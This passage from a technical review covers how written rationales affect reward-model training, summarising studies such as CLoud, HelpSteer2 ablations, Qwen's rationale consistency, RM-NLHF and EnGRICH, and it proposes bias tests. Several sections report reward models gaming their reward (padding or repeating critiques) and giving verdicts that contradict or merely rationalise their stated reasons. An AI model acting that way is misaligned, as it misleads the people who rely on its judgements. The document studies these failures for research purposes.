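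It also complicates the win rates, because GPT-4o was told to judge which answer was more "helpful, harmless, and concise", which gives an advantage to a model that has learned to be brief. Length can't be the whole explanation, since rationales also raised scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, which includes a length-corrected win rate. The improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, was small.

The clearest evidence that the text matters comes from experiments that corrupted the rationales but kept the labels correct. When Just and colleagues shuffled the detailed rationales so that each described a different pair, the model trained on them won less than 1% of comparisons with a model trained on the correct rationales. When they reversed the meaning of the general rationales, the model won 10%. The correct labels did almost nothing to offset the bad rationales in either case, which fits the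 suspicion that the rationale term outweighs the preference term. The win rate below 1% also suggests that the shuffled text damaged the model's ability to answer at all, in addition to any change in its preferences.

The model trained with rationales had more text to learn from for every pair, so some of its improvement may have come from practice at reading two answers closely. A control model trained to write a neutral summary of both answers would show how much of the gain depends on the reasons.

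The model learned faster from general rationales than from detailed ones. Just and colleagues suggest that phrases about clarity, conciseness and directness recur across many pairs, so the model can apply what it learns from one pair to the next. ReCouPLe benefited similarly from repetition. A reward trained with rationales may therefore learn stock phrases more readily than an observation that fits only one answer.

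Just and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that rationales reduce the number of comparisons a model needs. One condition is that the rationale contain little beyond what the label implies, or H(R|Z) ≤ η₁ for a small η₁. H(R|Z) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the rationale R once the label Z is known. A label carries at most one bit, so a rationale that meets this condition carries at most 1 + η₁ bits. That is hardly enough to identify which of several features decided the choice, which is the information needed in the case of the red and blue boxes. The theorem also concerns a model that takes the rationale as an input when predicting the label, whereas their training method has the model generate the rationale.

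The two models write such different answers that their implicit rewards must differ too. But Just and colleagues did not report whether the implicit reward learned with rationales ranks new pairs more accurately than the one learned from labels alone, so it is unclear whether the rationales made it a better measure of what people prefer.

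## Reward models that write reasons before giving a verdict

The method of Just and colleagues uses rationales during training, but the trained model doesn't write any in use. A generative reward model, by contrast, writes reasons every time it judges. If developers train it on raters' rationales, raters can influence the reasons it writes and, through them, its verdict.

### How written reasons reach the verdict

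A generative reward model's overall probability of naming output A as the better one depends on which critiques c it tends to write and on how it votes after each of them:

`P(A) = sum over all critiques c of  P(c) * P(A | c)`

Suppose the model compares the two answers about a drug's side effects, and answer A warns that the evidence is thin. Half of the model's critiques are favorable to the warning and half are unfavorable. The model picks A 90% of the time after a favorable critique and 40% of the time after an unfavorable one. Its overall probability of picking A is then 0.65, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score difference of log(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62.

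After developers train the model on rationales from raters who like caution, it praises the warning in 80% of its critiques. P(A) rises to 0.80 and the score difference to 1.39, so the leak on this pair is 0.77. If the model had picked A 65% of the time after either critique, the same training would have changed what it wrote about the warning but not how often it picked A.

Training on rationales can also change P(A | c), because the same weights produce the critique and the verdict. More accurate verdicts after such training therefore don't prove that the model reached them through its reasons.

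### Critiques that feed a number

In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) combined written critiques with a numerical score. Their model, CLoud, keeps the language model's usual last layer and adds a second one with a single output. It reads a prompt x and one response y, writes a critique c, and then computes a reward r(x, y, c) from all three. In their illustration, the model writes that an answer is correct but incomplete, and the reward is 0.379.

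Training takes three steps:

1. The model learns to imitate critiques from an outside source.
2. The trained model writes its own critiques of all the training responses, and these replace the originals.
3. The model trains on the preference labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, reading its own critiques. A second loss term keeps it in practice at writing them.

On RewardBench, CLoud models with 8 and 70 billion parameters beat conventional scalar reward models of the same size by 4.65 and 5.84 percentage points. When the models picked the best of 16 answers, CLoud's picks had a higher win rate against a reference model than the scalar models' picks, but only by 1.84 and 0.89 points.

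When Ankner and colleagues did not replace the outside critiques with the model's own in the second step, accuracy fell by 5.60 points for the small model and 3.03 for the large one, leaving the small model about a point below its conventional counterpart. The layer that produces the score had been trained on better critiques than the model could write itself. The drop in accuracy would be hard to explain if that layer ignored the text.

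Because the reward varies with the critique, Ankner and colleagues tried averaging the rewards from up to 16 critiques. This helped only on reasoning questions, by at most 0.70 points, and mainly on those with very short solutions.

Llama-3.1-405B, not human raters, generated all of these critiques. It also chose the preferred response in each pair, so the critiques and labels reflect the same model's judgments. Human critiques could disagree with the labels, or make correct points about an answer that the labels don't reflect. Ankner and colleagues did not test how the design performs with such critiques.

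*Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) describes a simpler arrangement, in which a separate language model writes the critiques and a scalar reward model takes them as part of its input. One high-quality critique was roughly equivalent to 40 ordinary preference pairs. The drawback is that the separate model must write a critique for every answer the reward model scores.

### Imitating raters' rationales

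The first public test with human rationales gave a discouraging result. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the HelpSteer2-Preference data to read a prompt and two responses, write a rationale like the raters', and end with a sentence naming the better response. They trained the model simply to predict the next token of the human text. They used up to three rationales for each pair and added a copy of every pair with the two responses swapped.

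They then removed one ingredient at a time. The table gives the overall RewardBench score and the scores for the two of its four categories that changed most.

| Model | Overall | Chat-Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct without further training | 84.0 | 70.2 | 86.0 |
| Trained to write a rationale and a verdict sentence | 88.1 | 82.2 | 84.9 |
| The same, with one rationale per pair | 86.1 | 71.7 | 87.2 |
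| The same, without the swapped copies | 86.8 | 76.1 | 86.0 |
| Trained to write only the verdict sentence | 88.4 | 78.7 | 85.3 |
| Trained to write only "Response 1" or "Response 2" | 90.0 | 80.0 | 90.9 |
| Best scalar model trained on preference labels alone | 92.7 | 83.5 | 96.0 |
| Best scalar model overall | 94.1 | 85.7 | 98.1 |

The model that learned only the choice beat the one that learned full rationales by 1.9 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can work out for itself why one response is better, and that this is more effective than basing its choice on human explanations. The gap between these models and the scalar models is larger, which they attribute to the task, since a model that compares two responses has to judge both and then weigh one against the other. The model that scored 94.1 can't be compared directly with any of these, because it also learned from the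 raters' helpfulness scores and used weight extrapolation.

In the ablations, dropping the reasons but keeping the verdict sentence raised the score by only 0.3 points. Most of the 1.9-point gap therefore lies between the verdict sentence and the bare choice, neither of which contains reasons. One possible cause is that the loss counts every token, so the word naming the winner has less influence when more text surrounds it.

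The rationales also helped in one category, Chat-Hard, where the model trained on full rationales scored 2.2 points higher than the one trained on the choice alone. Chat-Hard tests whether models can separate a great answer from a merely good one, which is close to what the raters were doing. The deficit came mostly from mathematics and code, where the model trained on rationales did slightly worse than it had before training. Raters' comments on general conversation were probably poor examples of how to check a proof.

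Wang and colleagues warn against reading too much into the result. They had about 6,600 pairs, all from general conversation, and raters wrote their reasons in no set format. A larger dataset, or one with more structured reasons, could lead to a different conclusion.

### Splitting rationales into points

Two years later, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen group and Fudan University used more structured reasons. For *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, they had GPT-5 split the raters' rationales from HelpSteer3 into separate points. GPT-5 kept only specific complaints that the responses supported, merged duplicates, and dropped general verdicts such as "perfectly helpful" and statements on which the raters contradicted each other. For evaluation, the team chose 1,000 pairs with three to seven points each (4.4 on average), divided equally between code, science, general conversation and languages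 other than English.

One prompt asked for advertisements for something called "Tips" that conveyed the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress and stayed within a limit of 100. The raters preferred response B, and their rationales contained four points: A never names the product, A uses hashtags, A exceeds the limit, and B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini also picked B, but its reasons were B's emoji and its labelling of the ads as under 100 characters, and included none of the four points. The larger o3 counted the characters, and its reasons included three of the four points, among them the missing name.

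Wang and colleagues call the share of human points that a model recovers its rationale consistency. The model lists its reasons, and another language model scores how well each of them covers each human point, from 0 (missing or vague) to 1 (fully covered). A program then finds the best way to pair them up, using each reason and each point at most once:

`consistency = total score of the best one-to-one pairing / number of human points`

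If the matches for four human points score 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, the consistency is 2.25/4, or 0.56. Each reason can match only one point, so a single broad reason can't get credit for several. When comparing models, the team also had each one list the same number of reasons, such as five, so that longer lists gave no advantage. The final figure is the average consistency over all pairs.

The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4 for consistency. Models that picked the right response equally often could differ widely in consistency, and o3-mini's score was almost half that of o3. The scores hardly depended on which model did the matching (R² = 0.983).

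A low score doesn't always mean the reasoning is bad, because the list of human points is incomplete. In the earlier research on sentence pairs, annotators who chose the same label often gave different kinds of reasoning for it. A model gets no credit for finding a real error that no rater mentioned. Scoring new raters' reasons for the same pairs would show how high people score.

### Rewarding the points that match

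The Qwen team used the same matching to train reward models, with reinforcement learning in place of imitation. The reward is a product:

`reward = rationale match * verdict accuracy`

Verdict accuracy is 1 if the model picks the preferred response and 0 otherwise. The rationale match is average precision, a measure from search-engine research that gives more credit for matches near the top of a list. Each reason that matches a human point adds the share of reasons, up to and including it, that have matched. The score is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human points.

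Suppose the raters made four points, and a model lists five reasons, three of which match. If the matches are in places 1, 3 and 4, the score is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/4, or 0.60. If they are in places 3, 4 and 5, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4, or 0.36. The formula has a loophole because adding reasons at the end of the list can never lower the score, and the team did not limit the length of the list during training. The loophole can't explain gains in consistency, because the team measured those with lists of fixed length.

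The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model judge the same pair several times, then makes judgements with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. The table shows a group of four invented judgements and how far each one's reward is from the group's average.

| Verdict | Rationale match | Distance, verdict-only reward | Distance, product reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.6 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
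| Right | 0.3 | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| Right | 0.1 | +0.25 | −0.15 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

The product reward makes the third judgement less likely even though its verdict is right. If all four verdicts had been right, the model would have learned nothing from this pair with a verdict-only reward, but the product reward would still have favoured the judgement with the best reasons.

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with each reward and kept the rest of the procedure identical.

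| Model and benchmark | Verdict-only reward | Product reward |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| 14B, JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| 30B, RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| 30B, JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |

Some of the largest gains were on code, which HelpSteer3 covers and HelpSteer2-Preference largely doesn't. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so the 30B model's improvement there amounts to 22 pairs. But both models improved on both benchmarks, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. When the team used the 30B reward models to train a language model, the product reward also led to a higher creative writing score, 69.1 against 62.0.

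Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 began at 0.25. Training with the verdict-only reward lowered it to 0.21, while training with the product reward raised it to 0.37. On the creative-writing benchmark, which came from different raters, the product reward raised consistency only from 0.24 to 0.25. This suggests that much of what the model learned was specific to HelpSteer3's raters and tasks. Verdict-only training lowered consistency on that benchmark to 0.17, however, so the human points may at least have prevented a decline.

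The team also tried rewarding only the rationale match. The model then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, because the reward did not require the two to agree.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The 2024 and 2026 experiments compared different things. At NVIDIA, the model that did better wrote no reasons. In the Qwen experiment, both models wrote reasons, and only the source of the feedback on those reasons differed. A model could do best with no reasons, worse with imitated ones, and well with reasons it developed through reinforcement learning, but neither experiment covers all three cases.

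How the text entered training probably mattered too. A model trained to imitate a rationale learns to reproduce everything in it, including the rater's stock phrases, vague praise and mistakes. It also learns to write like someone who already knows the answer, because raters usually explain a choice they have already made. A reward for matched points does not dictate the model's wording, and it excludes whatever GPT-5 discarded as vague.

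The two teams' experiments also differed in many other ways. The NVIDIA team trained an older 70-billion-parameter model on 6,600 pairs and tested it on RewardBench, while the Qwen team used newer, smaller models, more varied data and two other benchmarks. To isolate the effect of imitation, someone would have to train the same model on the same rationales in both ways.

*EnGRICH* comes close to doing this. Li and colleagues compared several training methods on two base models, and the table gives the average accuracy over seven benchmarks.

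| Training | Pairs | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 12,000 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Rewarding rationale consistency and verdict | 12,000 | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Rewarding the verdict only | 60,000 | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF | 60,000 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 60,000 | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Imitation and the consistency reward used the same 12,000 critiques from HelpSteer3, and the consistency reward did better on both models. Imitation made the smaller model worse than it was without training. This supports the view that imitation is the weaker way to use human text. However, reinforcement learning might have produced the gain without the critiques, so the comparison would be more convincing with a third model that received a verdict-only reward on the same 12,000 pairs.

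The consistency reward did not beat the verdict-only reward in this comparison, as it did in the Qwen team's, but the two results are compatible because the verdict-only model here had five times as many pairs. For a developer, this comparison may mean that 48,000 additional labels are about as useful as critiques for 12,000 pairs. Li and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and researchers sometimes tune their own methods more carefully.

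### Stretching a small supply of critiques

Human critiques are expensive, and most preference datasets contain none. RM-NLHF and EnGRICH therefore train a second model on the available human critiques, then use it to assess critiques for pairs that have no human critique.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced RM-NLHF in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They first measured how often a model gives the right verdict with a flawed critique, meaning one that shares too few of its main arguments with the human critique. On HelpSteer3, this happened in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of a specialised 7B reward model's. On mathematics problems, however, right answers hardly ever came from faulty solutions, because a wrong argument is unlikely to produce the correct number.

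Some of the "flawed" critiques may merely differ from the human one. Wang and colleagues checked their measure against 49 critiques they had labelled by hand, and it matched their labels on 45. Gemini matched only 36 when it judged the critiques without seeing the human text. Including the human critique made the judgments more accurate, though 49 examples is a very small sample.

Their reward adds to the verdict instead of multiplying it:

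`reward = 1 + λ * (1 if the critique is sound, otherwise 0)     if the verdict is right`

`reward = 0     if the verdict is wrong`

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the critique. A correct verdict with a bad critique still receives a reward of 1, whereas the Qwen team's multiplicative reward could give it 0. The human text therefore has less effect on the reward relative to the label.

For pairs without a human critique, an auxiliary reward model predicts this reward. It learns from the human critiques throughout training because the critiques it assesses keep changing. When Wang and colleagues left this model out, and rewarded critiques where they had human ones and verdicts elsewhere, the results were worse than with verdicts alone. They attribute this to the conflict between two standards of reward.

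Removing the critique reward from the full method lowered a 7B model's average accuracy. The paper reports a drop of 3.2 points, from 0.6481 to 0.6158, but the seven benchmark scores listed for the full method average 0.6344, which makes the drop 1.9 points. The full method scored higher on every benchmark.

The model also learned to exploit its reward. When Wang and colleagues rewarded it for the share of human arguments it covered, it wrote far too many arguments. They switched to a measure that also penalises superfluous ones, but after long training the model began to repeat the same critique. The reward for critiques rose while the verdicts got worse. They fixed this by instructing the model that compares the critiques to check for repetition first.

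EnGRICH keeps more of the detail in a critique. One auxiliary model learns from human critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should make. Another marks each point as matched (m), missing (u) or misstated (e) in the reward model's critique, and the marks combine into a score:

`score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)`

With three points matched, one missing and one misstated, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. Misstating a point lowers the score more than leaving it out. As in RM-NLHF, the score counts only when the verdict is right.

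The ablations suggest that human critiques help little if developers use them only on the pairs that have them. When Li and colleagues scored critiques only on the 12,000 pairs with human ones, Gemma's average accuracy fell from 70.3 to 67.4, the same as with a verdict-only reward. When they stopped training the model that lists the points once it had learned from the human critiques, the average fell to 66.7. In the full method, that model continues to learn from all 60,000 labels, so part of EnGRICH's advantage comes from making better use of the labels. The human text also seems to contribute, because accuracy rose steadily as Li and colleagues increased the number of critiques from zero to 12,000 and left the labels unchanged.

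### Reasons without raters

Other developers don't use human rationales. In Con-J, which Ye and colleagues proposed in 2024, a language model judges each pair several times and gives reasons each time. Training then favours judgements whose verdicts match the preference label over those that don't. The reasons improve only to the extent that good reasons tend to accompany correct verdicts, and RM-NLHF's figures cast doubt on that assumption.

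RationalRewards, a method for images, tells a model which image won and has it write the reasons. Another model learns to write similar reasons without being told the winner. Filtering out reasons from which the winner can't be recovered ensures that the rest fit the label, but not that they were why anyone preferred the image, since they were written to justify a known result.

With both methods, the reasons reflect the habits of the model that writes them, so developers cannot use them to learn why people preferred an output.

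### Reasons that decide and reasons that defend

A reward model may choose the winner as it reads the two responses and then write whatever supports its choice. The Qwen team found signs of this when they had DeepSeek-R1 label faults in the individual reasons their models gave. One fault was praising one response without comparing it to the other, and verdict-only training raised the share of reasons with this fault from 17.8% to 62.0%. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the model often decides first and then praises the winner.

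The figure describes what the reasons contain, though, so it does not show when the model reached its verdict. A model could choose a response because of a real strength and mention only that strength. The reward depended only on the verdict, so it did not encourage a fuller comparison.

With the product reward, one-sided praise fell to 0.05%, but this is no better as evidence that the reasons had begun to decide the verdict. When GPT-5 split the raters' rationales into points, it kept only complaints, so praise could almost never match a point and training would have removed it anyway. A model that decides the verdict first could adapt by listing the faults of the response it rejected. RM-NLHF's critiques changed in a similar way, using words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often than under verdict-only training, and "clear" and "comprehensive" less often.

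Other results show that a reward model's verdict can fail to follow from the reasons it writes. When the Qwen team rewarded a model only for its reasons, the model learned to give the raters' reasons and then reach the opposite verdict. CLoud is the clearest evidence that reasons can affect the verdict, because its accuracy depended heavily on whose critiques it was trained to use.

One step in EnGRICH tests the link more directly. When every judgement of a pair is wrong, Li and colleagues show the model one of its critiques with the missing and misstated points marked, and have it judge the pair again. They don't reveal which response won or that the verdict was wrong. If the new verdict is right, it replaces the old one in training. Leaving this step out lowered Gemma's average accuracy by one point, so revised reasons must sometimes have led to a different verdict. But a long list of faults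 in the critique may also have signalled that the model had picked the wrong response.

Developers could measure the effect of the reasons by getting two verdicts from the same model, one immediately and one after it has written its critique. If the two verdicts almost always agree, the critique has changed little. Developers could then give the model a critique it wrote on another occasion that favours the other response, and record how far P(A) moves. In the side-effects example, P(A) would drop from 0.9 to 0.4 if the verdict depends on the reasons, and stay at 0.65 if the reasons only justify a verdict the model would have given anyway.

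## Biases the reasons could pass on, and how to test for them

Training on raters' reasons could distort a reward model in at least four ways. The model could overvalue qualities that are easy to name, give more weight to raters who write fluently or at length, generalize one rater's habits to all raters, or learn from reasons that raters made up after choosing. No published experiment appears to have shown any of these effects in a text reward model trained on raters' own reasons. Researchers have shown parts of each mechanism, mostly with machine-written reasons or on other tasks, and the rest is inference.

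### Qualities that are easy to name

A short rationale gives only one or two reasons for a choice, so a training signal computed from it could make the model give more weight to an easily named quality, such as layout, than the rater did when choosing.

Just and colleagues obtained shorter answers with rationales, which shows that naming a quality can change how strongly a model favours it. Their UltraFeedback result is stronger evidence than their Orca result, because Orca's preferred answers were already shorter than the rejected ones (784 characters against 978), so its labels also favoured brevity.

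However, a language model wrote those rationales. Human raters may overstate easily named qualities, and a reward model may inherit the imbalance, but these are only inferences from the poster experiment and from how rarely raters mention influences such as agreement with the user. Naming a quality could also correct a bias. For example, raters' complaints about padding might lower the reward for length.

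### Raters who write more, or write better

With labels alone, every comparison counts once, however much the rater wrote. If the loss is summed over the tokens of the rationale, a 150-token rationale counts five times as much as a 30-token one, assuming that each token is equally hard to predict. Averaging over all the tokens in a batch preserves that ratio, but averaging within each rationale first removes the imbalance. The word limits in HelpSteer3-Preference keep the ratio to about five. The imbalance follows from the arithmetic of the loss. We can infer that it moves the learned scores towards the opinions of wordier raters, but nobody appears to have measured this effect.

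Fluency could matter wherever a language model interprets the rationale, as in explanation-based rescaling. RM-NLHF rewards critiques that resemble human ones, using a similarity measure that Wang and colleagues report is 85.71% accurate. They attribute weaker reward models and unstable training to its errors. If the errors occur mostly with clumsily written critiques, skilled writers have more influence on the reward. This is also an inference, which the team could check by sorting the errors by how well the rater wrote.

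### One rater's habits

The habits Chen and colleagues found in explanations of sentence pairs are visible even in writing style alone. The surface features of a single explanation were enough to tell which of four people had written it 50.2% of the time.

Language models can learn these habits too. Chen and colleagues trained a separate set of added weights for each annotator. They trained each set first to imitate that person's labels and explanations, and then to prefer them to another annotator's response to the same item. On one dataset, both responses in each pair had the same label, so the model had to learn mainly from the explanations. The second stage made the outputs easier to attribute to the right person.

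Those models were meant to imitate one known person. A reward model trained on many raters' rationales might also apply one person's habits to everyone, but this is an inference. If hundreds of raters contribute equally, their habits may largely cancel out. That is less likely when a few people do much of the work, as in the web-search experiment. Developers could delete the most prolific rater's rationales, keep that rater's labels, and retrain. If this changes the scores more than deleting the same number of randomly chosen rationales from other raters, the reward depends partly on that person's writing.

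### Reasons made up after the choice

Research on choice blindness shows that people can give convincing reasons for choices they never made. A reward model trained on invented reasons could learn to reward qualities that played no part in the rater's choice, though this is an inference.

The closest evidence on training suggests that reasons written after the fact can be useful. In *Joint Reward Modeling*, Yang, Long and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for edited images on preference labels and critiques written by GPT-5. The reward model's accuracy on one benchmark was 85.1% when GPT-5 had seen the score its critique was meant to explain, and 84.0% when it had not. Writing to justify a known score did no visible harm. But GPT-5 could look for real differences between the images, and the benchmark didn't test whether its reasons matched those of the people who had judged the images.

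### Why accuracy can miss a leak

Accuracy on held-out pairs measures only which output scores higher, so it misses any bias passed on by the reasons that changes the difference between the two scores without reversing their order. Average accuracy can also stay the same when rankings change. Two models that each rank 90% of pairs correctly can disagree on up to 20% of them if they make their mistakes on different pairs.

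The held-out pairs also tend to come from the same raters and language models as the training pairs, so a spurious feature predicts the labels in both. In the image version of the colour-swap test by Hwang and colleagues, a reward model trained only on labels from the Pull task ranked every familiar pair correctly, but only 5.3% of pairs with the colours swapped. Rationales that strengthen a model's reliance on a spurious feature could even raise its accuracy on held-out pairs, because the feature helps predict their labels.

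### The same labels with true, shuffled and no rationales

The most direct test varies the text and holds everything else fixed.

1. Choose one set of pairs and labels, one base model and one training procedure.
2. Train one model without rationales, one with each pair's own rationale, and one with rationales moved at random to other pairs.
3. Train a fourth model with neutral summaries of the outputs, about as long as the rationales.
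4. Repeat each training run with several random seeds, and compare the models' score differences on the same new pairs.

The model with no text is the baseline that the definition of a leak requires. Shuffling the rationales keeps the raters' vocabulary but breaks the link between each rationale and its pair of outputs. The summaries show how much of the effect comes from practice at describing outputs.

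Yang and colleagues ran a version of this test with 200,000 training samples. Their model computes a score and, during training, also learns to write the critique. The loss combines the two tasks, with a weight of 0.7 on the text:

`loss = 0.3 * preference loss + 0.7 * loss on the critique`

The finished model scores images without writing anything. The table gives its accuracy on two benchmarks after training with different texts.

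| Text used in training | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 65.2% |
| Short descriptions of the images | 82.3% | 67.1% |
| Critiques moved to other samples | 68.3% | 59.2% |
| Critiques written without seeing the score | 84.0% | 68.2% |
| Critiques written to match the score | 85.1% | 69.3% |

The matching critiques improved accuracy on EditReward-Bench by 5.9 points over no text. Descriptions without any judgement improved it by 3.1 points, so about half of the benefit may have come from learning to describe the images. The shuffled critiques lowered accuracy by 10.9 points, which accounts for most of the 16.8-point gap between matching and shuffled critiques. If researchers had compared only those two, they could easily have credited the whole gap to good reasons.

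*Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022), an earlier study using sentence pairs, tests whether explanations help only by making it harder for a model to overfit. If so, shuffled explanations should help too, but they left the model less robust to spurious correlations than matching explanations did.

Nobody appears to have published this test with human rationales and a reward model for text. Li and colleagues come close, but their main experiments vary the amount of human text, not whether it matches the pair. Just and colleagues shuffled machine-written rationales, but compared the trained models' answers rather than their rewards.

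Shuffling can also spoil the test if the rationales state a verdict. A rationale that begins "Response 1 is better" contradicts the label when it is moved to a pair that Response 2 won. The model may then do badly because of the false verdict, whether or not the reasons matter. Researchers can move rationales only between pairs with the same winner, or remove the verdicts first. They can also shuffle within each rater's work, which preserves that person's habits. If these shuffled rationales change the scores as much as the originals do, the effect comes from something other than the match between reason and pair, such as habit or vocabulary.

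### Keeping the label and changing the reason

Shuffling shows whether the match between reasons and pairs matters, but not which reason had which effect. To test the effect of a particular reason, researchers can keep each label and change only the stated reason. Suppose the preferred answer gives the right date and has a clearer layout. Researchers could train one model with the date as the stated reason and another with the layout. If the second model gives higher rewards to clearly laid-out answers on new pairs, the stated reason caused the difference.

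This test is subtler than the one by Just and colleagues because it uses true reasons. They reversed the meaning of their rationales, which made them contradict the labels, so their test measures the effect of wrong text but not the effect of a rater choosing one true reason over another.

The same method can test the influence of raters who write fluently or at length. An editor writes a terse and a polished version of each rationale, keeping the content the same, and the researchers train a model on each set. With explanation-based rescaling, they can compare the ratings before training. If the two versions give different results, the wording affects the reward independently of the reason.

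Invented reasons are harder to test for because researchers rarely know why a rater chose an output, but they can create cases where they do. If raters compare two versions of an answer that differ only trivially in wording, and most pick whichever appears second, position explains much of the pattern. Any rationale that says the chosen version is more accurate is then almost certainly invented. Training a reward model on the same labels with and without these rationales would show whether they raise the reward for answers that only sound accurate.

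### When the rationale gives the answer away

Another test is to train a model to predict the label from the rationale, without the prompt or the outputs. High accuracy may mean only that the rationale contains the verdict. This is called label leakage, and it differs from a leak into the reward, in which the rationale changes the scores a reward model learns.

HelpSteer2-Preference rationales usually state which response the rater preferred. A model given these rationales as input during training can learn to copy the stated preference and ignore the responses, which won't help it score responses that have no rationale. Deleting the sentence that states the preference may not be enough, since a criticism such as "Response 2 gets the date wrong" reveals almost as much.

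The order of sentences in an explanation can reveal the right answer. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) examines ECQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions with human explanations that usually defend the right option before dismissing the others. After training with explanations for 5% of the examples, a model's accuracy rose from 53.32% to 93.94% when it could read the test explanations in their original order. When the sentences within each test explanation were shuffled, the same model's accuracy rose from 54.95% to 76.66%, so much of the explanations' apparent value came from their order.

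*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to control for label leakage when measuring how well explanations help an observer predict a model's answer. The calculation also works with a rater's label in place of the model's answer. The observer is a second language model, T5, which makes three predictions for each example: from the input and explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. During T5's training, the researchers randomly leave out either the input or the explanation so that it learns to predict from whatever it receives.

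An explanation counts as leaking if the observer predicts the label correctly from the explanation alone. The researchers calculate the benefit of the explanation separately for leaking and non-leaking examples, and then give the two groups equal weight:

`benefit = accuracy with input and explanation - accuracy with input alone`

`LAS = (benefit in the leaking group + benefit in the non-leaking group) / 2`

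In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 rationales leak the label. In that group, adding the rationale raises the observer's accuracy from 70% to 98%, a benefit of 0.28. Among the other 100, it raises accuracy from 60% to 64%, a benefit of 0.04. The benefit averaged over all 1,000 rationales is 0.26, but LAS is 0.16 because it gives the two groups equal weight.

By this measure, human explanations leaked the label about 85% of the time in the CoS-E dataset and about 97% in e-SNLI. Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault, since a good explanation often makes the answer obvious. For example, one question is what runners may suffer after pushing themselves too hard. The explanation that they are "likely to be exhausted" reveals the answer, "exhaustion", but is still a sensible reason.

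LAS has two weaknesses for preference data. If 97% of rationales leak, half of the final score depends on the remaining 3%, which would be about 200 of the 6,618 pairs in NVIDIA's analysis. Because a preference has only two possible answers, the observer will also guess half of the labels correctly from rationales that reveal nothing, and those rationales will count as leaking. Researchers could reduce this second problem by requiring the observer to be right in several separate training runs. Even then, an invented reason can score as well as a real one, because LAS measures whether a rationale helps to predict the label. Only training a reward model shows whether the text changes its scores.

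### Pairs that differ in one feature

To find out which qualities the written reasons have led the reward model to score higher, researchers need test pairs that differ in one quality and little else. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) provides a good example of such tests, covering length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness with 100 questions for each.

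For each question, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, for example by adding redundant phrases, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites instead of using the original, so that both answers would have the traces that rewriting leaves. Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict served as the human preference.

The preference models favoured the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in about 40%. They included four scalar reward models trained on the same public collection of preference data and three commercial language models used as judges. Favouring a feature is not a bias in itself. Reward models strongly preferred lists, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

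Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences. The model tended to favor the exaggerated answers, which people slightly disfavored, so it was not just amplifying a human preference.

The training data partly explain these biases. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer had a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. A reward model can learn these patterns from the labels, and none of these biases required rationales, so they are the baseline for any test of raters' reasons. If a model trained with rationales prefers padded answers 65% of the time, the rationales account only for the difference between that rate and the rate for a model trained on the same labels without them.

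The study also shows that an ordinary benchmark can miss these biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which an answer with the exaggerated feature always lost. The average gap between how often the models and people favoured the exaggerated answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, while scores on RewardBench hardly changed. However, disagreement with people rose slightly for lists and sycophancy.

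The human judgements may not be a neutral standard. For at least four of the five features, participants had to justify every choice in writing, and the instructions warned that the researchers would not accept submissions without enough detail. If having to give a reason draws people towards choices that are easy to defend, it could have affected these judgements. The sample is also small for detecting whether reasons pass on a bias. With 100 pairs, a preference rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so a test of rationales should use more pairs and compare the size of the score differences as well as which response scores higher.

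### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer has 10,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer usually contains more facts and is also longer. The reason raters give most often is that the answer is "more detailed". The developer trains four scalar reward models on the same labels: one without rationales, one with the original rationales, one with shuffled rationales, and one with rationales in which an editor has replaced every mention of detail with another true reason.

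The developer then builds two sets of test pairs. In the first, one answer has 200 extra words of padding and no new facts. In the second, both answers are the same length, but one has two more facts. The last two columns show how much higher, on average, each model scores the padded answer and the answer with more facts.

| Text used in training | Ordinary accuracy | Padding, same facts | More facts, same length |
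|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | +0.10 | +0.60 |
| True rationales | 75% | +0.50 | +0.65 |
| Shuffled rationales | 73% | +0.12 | +0.55 |
| Mentions of detail replaced | 74% | +0.15 | +0.58 |

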